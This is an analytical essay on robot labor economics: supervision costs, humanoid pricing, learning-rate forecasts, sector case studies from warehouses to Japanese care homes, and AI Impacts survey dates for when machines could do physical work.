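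Reliability largely determines how many robots a supervisor can handle. If each robot attempts one task a minute and a person needs three minutes to sort out each failure, one supervisor can keep up with about three robots at 90% reliability, and the cost is about $28 per human-equivalent hour. At 99%, the supervisor can handle 33 robots, and the cost falls to $9. At 99.9%, it is just over $7. Going from 90% to 99% therefore saves $19 an hour, while going from 99% to 99.9% saves less than $2, although the second improvement could be worth far more where a failure breaks something or stops a production line. The calculation ignores the time that robots spend waiting for help.

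Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, argued that one person could supervise 50 or more robots by stepping in only when something unusual happens. He is chief technology officer of Plus One Robotics, which sells supervised parcel-handling robots. Teleoperation, by contrast, takes up nearly all of one person's attention per robot, which would raise the cost in the example to about $70. An operator abroad earning $5 an hour would lower it to about $20, less than the local worker costs, but the employer would then have moved the work abroad instead of automating it.

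### What robots cost now

The most detailed public prices come from Agility Robotics, which had to disclose its finances to go public. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports that customers can rent the next version of the company's Digit robot for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee. They can also buy one for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over five years, renting costs $535,000 and buying costs about $400,000.

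*A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) reports that renting Agility's Digit robot costs about $17 an hour if it works two ten-hour shifts six days a week, but about $51 if it works one shift for 40 hours a week. Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits, and Digit costs less only if it works at least 68 hours a week. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's analysis of Agility's filing, puts the full cost of a typical American warehouse worker at $24 to $28 an hour, so Digit would have to work slightly more hours to cost less.

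These comparisons assume that Digit works as fast as a person, but Agility has not published how many containers Digit moves in an hour. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that matching one worker currently takes about two humanoids. If that applies to Digit, it costs about $34 per human-equivalent hour on two long shifts, which is more than the worker costs.

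Agility also claims that a buyer recovers the purchase price in about 1.1 years. Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026) notes that this figure leaves out deployment and maintenance costs and assumes that the robot works 120 hours a week. Adding those costs, while keeping Agility's assumption that wages rise 5% a year, lengthens the payback to 1.4 years. If the robot works at half of human speed, the payback takes 3.4 years. If every ten robots also need a supervisor, it takes 4.6 years, nearly all of the five years that Agility expects a Digit to last.

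The five-year life is also unproven. In 2025 Agility wrote down the value of its equipment, mostly robots at customers' sites, by $2.8 million, and Sankar suspects that some older robots did not last five years. Huxiu knew of no project whose operator had published the robot's price, working hours, human interventions and savings together.

Other humanoids are far cheaper. Unitree's G1 starts at 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) and its R1 Air at 29,900 yuan (about $4,300), according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. But they are less capable, and Americans may not be able to buy them because US regulators have moved to ban imports of Chinese humanoids. The Daily Upside's *Humanoid Robots Can Outrun Usain Bolt, But Complex Tasks Are Taking Longer* reports that JPMorgan puts the price of a robot ready for supply-chain work at about $120,000.

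1X sells its NEO home humanoid for $20,000 or rents it for $499 a month (Hale, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*). If a NEO did two hours of chores a day at 40% of human speed, the rent would come to about $21 per hour of human-equivalent work. In China, one company charges 3,000 yuan (about $446) a month for a household robot that costs more than 20,000 yuan to build (廖, 2026, *Renting robots, by the month*). The company needs about seven months' rent to recover the building cost.

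Low robot rents don't always mean cheap labor. Renting a popular humanoid in China cost tens of thousands of yuan a day in early 2025 and now often costs less than 1,000 yuan (about $150), according to Taralej's *Хуманоидните роботи в Китай вече се наемат на рекордно ниски цени*. Rents fell because so many companies began offering the robots, which customers mostly hire to dance and greet visitors.

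### How far could costs fall?

Several forecasters expect robots to become much cheaper to use than they are today. The table compares Todd's estimate with those of the consultancy Roland Berger (*Labor for 2 dollars per hour*, 2026), the investment bank William Blair, and the market research firm IDTechEx (reported in EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*).

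| Estimate | Cost of an hour of robot time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Under $1 eventually | Purchase, maintenance, electricity and computing, for a robot working around the clock |
| Roland Berger | About $2 in the future | Running costs, but not the robot itself |
| IDTechEx | Under $5 by around 2030 | Industrial sites that keep robots busy |
| William Blair | Under $10 by the early 2030s | Operating costs once robots cost $20,000 to $30,000 each |

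Todd reached his figure using a learning rate, the percentage by which a product's unit cost falls each time output doubles. (Researchers usually count every unit ever made, but while output grows exponentially, yearly and total output double at about the same pace.) Solar energy had a rate of about 20%, and he found estimates for other industries between 5% and 40%. He started from a robot that costs $100,000 and assumed ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in output. The choice of rate makes an enormous difference:

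| Learning rate | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 5% | about $60,000 |
| 20% | about $11,000 |
| 40% | about $600 |

Agility's targets imply a rate near the middle. Sankar reports that a Digit will cost about $150,000 to build at launch, and that Agility is aiming for $75,000 at 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 a year takes 3.3 doublings, so each doubling would have to cut the cost by about 24%. These are plans, and nobody yet has a long enough record of building the same humanoid to measure a rate.

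Prices can also fall because companies sell smaller robots. Unitree sold five humanoids in 2023 at nearly 600,000 yuan each, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, but its current G1 is cheaper mostly because it is smaller. IDTechEx expects the average price of a humanoid to fall from about $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 in 2030, which would reflect such changes as well as real savings. Better hands could raise costs, since actuators and joints already make up more than half of the build cost, according to William Blair.

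A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about 79 cents an hour for purchase, maintenance and electricity, in line with Todd's estimate. If the robot works at 40% of human speed and every ten robots need one $25-an-hour supervisor, the cost rises to about $8 per human-equivalent hour, three-quarters of which is the supervisor's pay. Todd specified robots that can substitute for people, and expected demand to be lower while they perform badly, so the estimate is best understood as the cost of robots that are already reliable and fast.

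Bain's *Humanoid Robots at Work*, a brief by another consultancy, predicted parity much sooner, with robots probably doing a wide range of physical tasks within five years at a cost that "rivals or beats human labor". Its evidence included a fall of at least 40% in the unit cost of humanoids between 2022 and 2024, and a Unitree robot priced at $16,000, about what a full-time worker earns in a year at the US federal minimum wage. That comparison fails because the robot can't do the worker's job. Bain still advised most companies that it was too soon to invest significant capital.

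### Why firms leave some feasible tasks to people

A robot that costs less per hour than a worker may still lose money if there is too little work for it. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for computer vision in *Beyond AI Exposure*. They identified 414 tasks in US businesses outside farming that a vision system could in principle do, such as checking products for defects, and asked people familiar with each task how accurate a system would have to be to replace a worker. They estimated the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years, and compared it with what firms of different sizes pay people for the same work.

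If a bakery's five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that engineering alone costs about $1.8 million up front and $243,000 a year for a typical system, so the bakers would keep doing the checks.

Across the economy, they found that firms would save money by automating tasks that make up only 23% of the pay for vision work. When they assumed free data and computing and a small engineering team, the share rose to 49%. Some tasks would not be worth automating even with a $1,000 system, because the workers are poorly paid, spend little time on the task or work at small firms. The economist Antonin Bergeaud, who was not involved in the study, told The Decoder that earlier estimates often assumed "that if a job can be automated, it will be."

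Later work by overlapping teams has changed the numbers but not the basic argument. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, assumed that firms could automate part of a task, and estimated that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks. Each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last, so the cheapest arrangement is often a system that handles the easy cases while a person handles the rest. Far more work would be worth automating if many firms shared one system. Li, Qiu and Thompson (2025), in *AI and Scale*, projected that 23% of firms, employing 60% of workers, would use computer vision by 2035 as computing gets cheaper.

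General-purpose robots could partly avoid the bakery's problem by doing several jobs. The $25,000 robot in the earlier example costs about $16,700 a year with maintenance, more than the bakery would save on checking ingredients. But the checks would take up only about a quarter of its working time, so it could pay for itself if it also washed trays and carried flour. Each extra task needs its own setup and training, however, and a robot that needs an engineer for every new job has the same cost problem as the vision system.

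Large firms have enough work to keep a humanoid robot busy, but they can also afford machines designed for one job, so the humanoid has to beat those machines as well as the worker. Edwards says that in the best demonstrations, humanoids sort around 1,000 parcels an hour, while specialized machines sort between 1,300 and nearly 3,000.

### Wages and the date of parity

The highest price at which a robot is worth buying rises and falls with wages. In the example with ten robots per supervisor, it is about 2,600 times the hourly wage, if supervisors and workers earn the same:

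| Hourly wage | Highest price worth paying for the robot |
|---|---|
| $25 | about $66,000 |
| $10 | about $26,000 |
| $3 | about $8,000 |

At a learning rate of 20%, it takes about three doublings of output to halve the cost of a robot. If one country's wages are half another's, robots would therefore match the cost of its workers about three years later if output doubled every year, or six years later if it doubled every two. At one-eighth of the wages, the delay would be about nine years or 19 years. Borrowing also tends to cost more in poorer countries, and repair technicians may be harder to find. Since most of the world's physical workers live in poorer countries, robots could undercut workers in the United States long before they could undercut most workers elsewhere.

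Low wages don't rule out early adoption. China has lower labor costs than America but installs more factory robots than any other country. Its labor costs are also rising faster than America's, which EMSNow's report describes as a long-term reason to automate.

Falling wages could delay parity even in rich countries. If AI takes over cognitive jobs first, some of the people who lose them will look for physical work, and employers may be able to pay less for it. Robots could also lower wages. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers lowers wages by about 0.4%. If wages halved from $25 to $12.50, the highest price worth paying for the robot would also halve, and manufacturers would need another three doublings to reach it.

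Wages might not fall, though. Minimum wage laws limit how far they can fall, and cheaper cognitive work could make people richer and increase demand for builders, cooks and carers. In Li, Qiu and Thompson's model, real wages keep rising as automation spreads, but it covers only computer vision, which can do a small share of all work. Wages would also have to fall a long way to undo a large cost advantage. A $25,000 robot with one supervisor for every ten robots would remain cheaper than a worker until wages fell below about $9.50 an hour.

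## Which kinds of physical work are being automated first?

Robots take over physical work one task at a time, and how soon they take over each one depends on the workplace as well as the skill involved. A machine that could not work in a family kitchen may work for years in a warehouse or a mine, where the owner can arrange the site to suit it. Employers in farming, construction and care work all report labor shortages, but robots have advanced much further in some of these fields than in others.

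### Warehouses

Amazon deployed its millionth robot in mid-2025, and the fleet works at more than 300 sites, according to Amazon. GeekWire put Amazon's warehouse staff at about 1.2 million, so Amazon had nearly as many robots as warehouse workers. Amazon started building the fleet in 2012, when it bought the robot maker Kiva Systems.

Most of these robots are low, wheeled machines that slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker, who picks out the item. The worker walks much less but still handles the products. Robots with arms came later. According to Amazon, Robin, the first arm its robotics division deployed, lifts boxed parcels off a conveyor belt and puts them on a wheeled robot.

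Vulcan, the arm that picks and stows individual products, does a much harder job. It stands in a fixed spot inside an area that people don't enter, and it calls a person when it cannot manage an item. When Amazon introduced Vulcan in 2025, it said the arm could handle about three-quarters of the types of item the company stores. Even with that limit, the robot is useful in a warehouse, because the software tracks what is in each bin and can assign the difficult items to human pickers.

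Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads heavy boxes from trailers and containers onto a conveyor. Rivière and Denain put its price at $300,000 to $500,000 and judge that it works faster than a person, though an employee has to move it to each new container. A $400,000 purchase price spread over five years of two eight-hour weekday shifts comes to about $19 an hour. The purchase can pay off because the robot is fast and the job is hot, heavy and hard to fill. Boston Dynamics reports that Stretch has moved a million boxes, and that its engineers learned from customer trials to expect dust, humidity, broken trailer floors and boxes in worse condition than they had assumed.

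It is hard to tell how much labor all this has saved. Robots now help with about 75% of Amazon's deliveries, according to Particle's *Amazon Reaches One Million Robots and Unveils DeepFleet AI Model*, and packages shipped per employee rose 22-fold, from 175 in 2015 to 3,870. But Amazon also took over much of its delivery from outside carriers over the same period, which would have raised the number even without robots. Amazon emphasizes the jobs that robots create, and Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model* quotes the company as saying that its newest type of warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more maintenance and engineering staff. Those workers are a small part of a warehouse's workforce, so the figure doesn't show whether total employment rose or fell.

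How quickly warehouses are automated depends largely on their buildings. A company gets the most out of warehouse robots when it designs the site for them or removes the existing equipment. Staples Canada removed the conveyors from its largest fulfillment center, which handles nearly half of its national online orders, and replaced them with robots. Amazon has hundreds of older sites, and refitting one disrupts work there.

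### Factories

Scripted robots took over most welding and painting in car plants decades ago. People still do much of the work between the machines, such as loading parts, connecting cables and fitting trim. Rivière and Denain describe a view that factories have already split their work so thoroughly between specialized machines and human judgment that few jobs remain for a more dexterous robot to take over. The opposing view is that cheaper, more flexible robots would bring automation to small factories.

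The best-known attempt to put a humanoid into this gap was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure announced a commercial agreement with BMW in January 2024, and in February 2025 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet of robots" was "performing end-to-end operations" there. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that only one Figure robot worked at a time, practicing a single task outside production hours. The robot started doing that task during live production around the end of March.

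At BMW, Figure's robots took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. The company's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that by the end of the project, Figure's robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of running time, contributing to 30,000 cars. They placed three parts per car, which took some skill because each part had to land within 5 millimeters of its position in about two seconds.

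The robots ran for 1,250 hours and completed 30,000 cycles, an average of 150 seconds per cycle. BMW's line required a full cycle every 84 seconds, so the robots either spent much of their time waiting or were slower than the line required. At the required pace, a person could have loaded the same parts in 700 hours, or about four months of full-time work.

Figure set targets of more than 99% accuracy per shift and no human interventions, but its account gives no results for either. Figure did report that the forearm failed most often. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) describes the project as an 11-month pilot with two robots, which Figure has since retired. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*, an Argentine news report from late 2026, overstates the project, crediting the work to the newer Figure 03 and adding assembly and inspection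 to the list of tasks.

Agility's Digit has a longer record of paid work. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* reports that it has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage containers) for the logistics company GXO, which rents the robots. GXO signed the agreement in June 2024 and Agility announced the 100,000th tote in November 2025, so the robots moved an average of fewer than 300 per working day. Outsiders can't calculate each robot's speed without knowing how many GXO used, but one person could probably have moved 300 totes in a couple of hours.

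CATL, a Chinese battery maker, says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Many robots have failed at this kind of task because the connectors hang from flexible cables that twist and sag. CATL is reporting on its own plant, but if an outsider confirmed the figure, it would be the strongest evidence so far of humanoids doing a dexterous factory job.

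La Opinión puts the number of commercial humanoid robots at work worldwide in mid-2026 at 7,000 to 8,000, including about 250 Digit robots and about 150 made by Figure. Even if all of them worked in factories, they would equal less than 0.2% of the 5 million conventional robots there.

Chef Robotics makes robot arms that put portions of food into trays for ready meals in food factories. According to its *100 million servings and counting*, the company avoided restaurants because a fast-casual kitchen assembles meals for only about four hours a day, and one worker handles every ingredient. A food factory runs for 16 hours a day, and each worker handles one to four ingredients per shift. Chef Robotics' software may be no better than a humanoid's, but factory work keeps its robots busy and is quick for them to learn.

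### Mines

Driverless haul trucks carry rock and ore from the shovel to a crusher or dump, on roads that the mine owns. Komatsu's 930E, one of the larger models, carries about 290 tonnes. Pitts, in the trade publication Skillings, reports that Komatsu commissioned its thousandth truck of this class in April 2026 and that its driverless trucks have moved 11.5 billion tonnes. Caterpillar, Komatsu's main rival, had moved more than 5 billion tonnes by September 2022, the last billion in nine months, according to its *Milestone* (2022).

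Growth has recently been fastest in China. Mining Technology, citing the data company GlobalData, reports that China had 2,090 driverless trucks in July 2025, up from 562 a year earlier. Australia, the early leader, went from 927 to 1,024. Canada had 344 and Chile 208. EACON, a Chinese supplier, now says it alone has delivered more than 3,000, according to Skillings. Many Chinese trucks are much smaller than Komatsu's, so China's share of the tonnage is smaller than its share of the trucks.

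The usual estimate is that driverless fleets move 15% to 25% more material than crewed ones on comparable routes. It comes from Minermundo's *Autonomous Haulage Fleets in Australia* (2026), a trade blog post about the Pilbara, the iron ore region of Western Australia. The post doesn't name the mines behind the figure. A plausible explanation for the gain is that driverless trucks don't stop for shift changes or meals, or slow down late at night.

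The labor saving is probably larger. A truck that runs 168 hours a week needs about four drivers, and mining companies in the Pilbara fly in and house many of their workers. A thousand driverless trucks do the work of about 4,000 drivers, although the mine also needs people to monitor the fleet and maintain its equipment.

The evidence that driverless mining trucks are safer is weaker than it looks. Minermundo's *Autonomous Haulage in 2026* (2026) reports that driverless trucks in the Pilbara have never killed anyone. Powered haulage is dangerous, and Deloitte cites US data showing that accidents with such equipment killed nine miners and injured 185 in the first half of 2021, though this includes loaders, locomotives and underground vehicles. But deaths are rare even in mining, at roughly one for every 15 to 20 million hours worked in American mines. If the Pilbara has averaged 500 driverless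 trucks over ten years, each running 6,000 hours a year, they have run for 30 million hours. Having no deaths in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to one per 10 million hours, which is higher than the American rate. A better argument for their safety is that nobody is in the cab when a truck rolls over or goes off the edge of a road.

People still operate most of the shovels that load the trucks, as well as the bulldozers, graders and water trucks that keep the roads usable. They also do the blasting and nearly all the repairs. When a crewed truck enters the driverless zone, the system's safety rules slow everything down, and according to Minermundo the resulting losses have been larger than suppliers led mines to expect. Mines get the full benefit of driverless trucks only when they convert a whole area at once. Freeport-McMoRan, for instance, converted a fleet of 33 trucks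 at its Bagdad copper mine in Arizona.

### Farms

Milking robots are one of the oldest successes in automating delicate physical work. The first went into service on Dutch farms in 1992, and farmers now use tens of thousands of them, mostly in northern Europe. A cow enters the stall when she wants to, attracted by feed. A sensor finds her teats, and an arm cleans them and attaches the milking cups. One robot serves about 60 cows.

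Robots can milk cows even though udders vary and cows move. The stall holds each cow in roughly the same place, and the robot identifies her by a tag and has a record of where her teats were last time. A missed attempt matters little because the arm can try again. Farmers also breed and select cows partly for udders that suit the machine. They have a strong reason to buy a robot, because otherwise someone has to milk the herd at least twice a day, every day of the year.

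Tractors have automated steering, but most still carry a driver. According to the US Department of Agriculture, 52% of midsize American farms and 70% of large crop farms used satellite-guided steering in 2023. In 2022 John Deere introduced a tractor that can till a field with an empty cab while the farmer checks on it by phone. Driving in a field is easier than driving on a city street because the field is usually empty. The rest of the driver's job is harder to automate, including noticing when a plow clogs, refilling the seed, and taking the tractor along public roads to the next field.

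Fruit picking has remained manual for much longer. In greenhouse tests published in 2020, a European research robot took 24 seconds to pick a sweet pepper. It successfully picked 18% of the fruit in an ordinary crop and 61% when conditions suited it. The task is hard because leaves hide the fruit, each one hangs differently, ripe ones grow next to unripe ones, and a bruise makes the fruit worthless. Startups have since built faster machines for strawberries, apples and tomatoes, but crews still pick nearly all such fresh fruit by hand.

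The exceptions involved changing the fruit. In the early 1960s, researchers in California bred a tomato plant whose tough-skinned fruit ripened all at once, and engineers built a harvester that cut down the whole plant. After the United States ended its program for Mexican guest workers in 1964, growers of canning tomatoes switched to the machine within about five years. The machine could dent the fruit slightly, which didn't matter for canned sauce but kept growers of fresh tomatoes from using it.

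Harvests are also short. A picking machine that runs 16 hours a day for eight weeks works about 900 hours a year, while a milking robot that runs 20 hours a day for 350 days works 7,000. The picking machine would have to cost about one-eighth as much to match the milking robot's cost per hour of use.

### Building sites

Most construction robots do one step of a much longer process. Rivière and Denain mention machines for demolition, bricklaying and surveying. Other robots drill ceilings, tie reinforcing bars or print floor plans on bare concrete. These steps are repetitive, and a machine can often do them faster than a person.

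According to press reports in 2015, a bricklaying machine called SAM laid 800 to 1,200 bricks a day, compared with 300 to 500 for a mason. But it needed one worker to load it and another to smooth the mortar, and masons still did the corners and other awkward places. If bricklaying accounted for 5% of the labor in a building, a machine that did all of it without workers would cut total labor by 5%, and one that did only the straight walls would save less.

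Automation has barely affected productivity in construction. Economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson calculated in 2023 that value added per American construction worker, adjusted for prices, was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Part of the decline may reflect how statisticians measure the price of buildings, but they found that physical measures, such as homes built per worker, had also fallen or stagnated. Rivière and Denain point out that fully automating even the individual steps would be a major advance for such an industry, and that the United States is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled construction workers.

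Robots have trouble with construction because the site changes every day. Walls get closed up, pallets are left in the way, and the floor may be mud. The robot has to travel to each new location, where someone has to set it up. Several trades share the space, so people are always close by. Plumbing and wiring also take place in cramped spaces where the robot would have trouble seeing, as it would when connecting cables inside a computer.

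Moving the work indoors solves most of these problems. A factory can build wall panels or whole rooms in controlled surroundings and deliver them to the site. But demand for buildings rises and falls steeply, and a factory has fixed costs even in bad years. Katerra, an American startup that tried to build this way on a large scale, raised about $2 billion and went bankrupt in 2021.

### Care homes

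Japan has tried harder than any other country to automate care. Its government subsidizes approved types of care robot, and the largest subsidies go to machines for physical work. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports that care providers can get up to 1 million yen (several thousand dollars) for a robot that helps with lifting or bathing, compared with 300,000 yen for other devices.

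Care homes use bed sensors much more than lifting aids or robots that talk to residents. In an official survey of 8,955 care providers in October 2025, 66.7% of residential homes used bed sensors every day. Only 9.1% used a lifting aid every day, and 1.0% of all providers used a robot that talks to residents. Bed sensors alert staff when a resident moves or gets up, which saves staff from checking every room at night, but the sensors don't do any physical handling.

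Care workers might not want the other machines, as the anthropologist James Wright saw during seven months in a Japanese care home that was trying out three robots: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a robot seal; and Pepper, a small humanoid that led activities. He told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that he had expected the staff to welcome Hug because more than 80% of them reported back pain. They rejected it, perhaps more firmly than the other two. Some thought it disrespectful to move residents by machine "like a piece of luggage", and wanted to care for people with their own hands.

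The robots also made work, because somebody had to clean, store and update them and move them from room to room, which took time away from the residents. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024), a review of Wright's book, recounts that the home eventually sent them back. But the staff kept using tablets for their records, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted.

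Wright studied one home, which used an earlier generation of robots. Larger studies have found better results. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston followed Japanese nursing homes over time and found that those that adopted robots tended to have more staff, keep them longer, and have fewer residents with pressure ulcers or in restraints. Homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff, and the additional staff were all on non-regular contracts, according to *Robot Adoption Brings Benefits to Japan’s Aging Society*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

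Those homes also seemed to have better management, which could explain both the robots and the staffing. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the robots, and again found that homes with robots had less difficulty keeping staff and employed more people on flexible contracts. This is consistent with Wright's findings, because the link between robots and staffing was strongest for monitoring robots, which his care home did not trial. Lee and colleagues also found that robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls.

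If the studies are right, the robots make the job easier, so homes can hire and keep more people. This is not evidence that robots are replacing carers. Japan will need about 570,000 more carers by 2040, according to OKdiario's *Japón lanza una estrategia con 10 millones de robots*, and its government wants 10 million robots in use by then, in 18 fields including care. The government has missed this kind of goal before, with a vision published in 2007 of daily life in 2025 that included robots throughout.

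Robots in recent trials have mostly avoided touching people. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid on wheels guides visitors around a Nagoya hospital and clears tables. In October 2026 a developer showing a laundry robot told the South Korean newspaper Financial News that it was aimed at tasks that care staff don't have to do themselves. Lifting, bathing and taking people to the toilet remain the hardest tasks because the robot has to bear a frail person's weight, the person may resist or panic, and a mistake can break a hip.

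### Commercial laundries

Folding household laundry is still mostly a laboratory task for robots, but some commercial laundries already pay for robots to do similar work. IFR's *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (2023) describes large plants that process up to 100 tonnes of textiles a day with almost no manual work except feeding towels and sheets into the folding machines. That job is unpleasant. Trend (2022) describes an Australian laundry where 200 people process 700,000 towels and sheets a week in temperatures of up to 50°C (122°F).

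Dyna Robotics sells robots with two fixed arms that fold towels and napkins. At Monster Laundry, they folded 200,000 towels in three months, and ten commercial clients accepted 99% of them. That total is only about two days' work at the Australian laundry. heise online reports that Dyna's robots run for up to 16 hours a day at hotels and laundries, but work more slowly than people.

The robots succeeded because the job is narrow. Hotel towels are rectangles, and thousands are the same size. The robot stays at one table, and someone can redo a bad fold. The hard part of folding napkins is separating one from the pile, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025), and a policy that has learned to recover after grabbing two can repeat that skill all day. Household laundry lacks this repetition. The home folding robot that Weave Robotics began selling in February 2026 takes 30 to 90 minutes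 per session, according to Electronics360's *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription* (2026).

### What the early cases have in common

Roboticists commonly expect automation to come first where the surroundings are controlled, small errors do no harm, the objects are alike, no people are nearby, and the work is dangerous or hard to staff. The table is a rough check of those expectations against nine tasks.

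| Task | Controlled surroundings | Forgiving of small errors | Uniform objects | No people nearby | Dangerous or hard to staff | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauling ore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Thousands of driverless trucks |
| Carrying shelves in a warehouse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Most of Amazon's million robots |
| Driving a tractor in a field | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Automatic steering common, empty cabs rare |
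| Folding hotel towels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Paid use on a small scale |
| Milking cows | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Tens of thousands of robots |
| Loading sheet metal at BMW | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Pilot ended |
| Picking fresh fruit | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Nearly all by hand |
| Building a house | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Machines for single steps |
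| Lifting a care home resident | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | 9.1% of Japanese homes use an aid daily |

Controlled surroundings are the best predictor of which tasks are automated first. Every task where automation is in wide use has them, and the three tasks at the bottom of the table at least partly lack them. Labor shortages are a poor predictor, because fruit growers, builders and care homes are all desperate for workers and have automated little. A shortage gives employers a reason to buy robots only if the robots can do the job. It mattered for canning tomatoes only because breeders and engineers had a machine ready.

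Objects don't have to be uniform for a robot to handle them. Cows vary a great deal, but the stall and the robot's records make up for it. Boxes in a trailer vary too, and Stretch copes with them. Automation seems to depend more on whether the employer can remove variety cheaply, either by arranging the workplace or by sending difficult cases to a person.

Tractors are an exception, since field work has every feature in the table and yet most tractors still have drivers. One person in a modern tractor already covers a very large area, and only for part of the year, so removing the driver saves little. A haul truck runs around the clock and needs four drivers, so automating it saves more. The table should therefore include a sixth feature, enough hours of the same work to keep an expensive machine in use. This also explains why Chef Robotics went to food factories and why milking was automated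 long before fruit picking.

The check is loose because the yes and no ratings are judgment calls, and anyone who already knows which tasks were automated can find features that fit. Robotaxis show that enough money and time can make up for the absence of nearly all these features. They drive on public streets among pedestrians, where a small error can kill.

General-purpose robots might not need uniform objects, prepared workplaces or long hours of the same job. But lifting frail residents and working among builders would probably still be automated late, because frail people are easily hurt and building sites are crowded.

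## When do experts, surveys and forecasting platforms expect robots to do physical work?

Forecasts of when robots will do physical work range from the next few years, according to the head of a German robotics company, to 2098, according to the combined forecast of AI researchers. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they are forecasting different stages, from a robot being able to do a job to robots doing most jobs.

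### Two dates from one survey

The longest-running survey is by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has run it four times since 2016 with researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. AI Impacts asks some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

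AI Impacts combines the answers to each question into one curve and reports the year when the chance reaches 50%. It published its fourth survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates below for that survey come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, and the dates for the 2023 survey come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

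| Survey taken | Researchers | Better at every task | Every occupation automatable | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

"Every task" includes physical work such as folding sheets and fitting pipes, so the gap between the two dates can't be the time robots will need to catch up with software. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that were better and cheaper at every task could do every job, and the second date should come no later than the first. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think definitions and wording explain part of it.

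The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats the later date as covering economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts' definition is only about whether machines could be built, not whether anyone buys them.

The earlier questions are a more likely cause. Before answering the occupations version, researchers estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

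Even when the definition stays the same, forecasts depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asks some people for the years in which the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others for the chance after a fixed number of years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

Analysts then turn the answers into a date by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and merging the curves. Both steps take judgment, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains. If someone's highest answer is a 20% chance in fifty years, the year their curve reaches 50% depends mostly on the shape the analyst chose. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 100 years, but the combined curve gave about 120.

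Both dates are for cost parity, the stage when machines could do the work for less money than people. Neither includes the years needed to build and sell the robots. Researchers also seem unsure of their forecasts. The date by which machines could do every occupation moved 48 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and respondents in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would be better than people at every task by 2027.

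The latest answers date from December 2024, before π0.5, Dyna-2 and GPT-6 Astra. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies. It probably has few roboticists too, since none of the six journals and conferences it drew on specializes in robotics.

### Laundry and Lego

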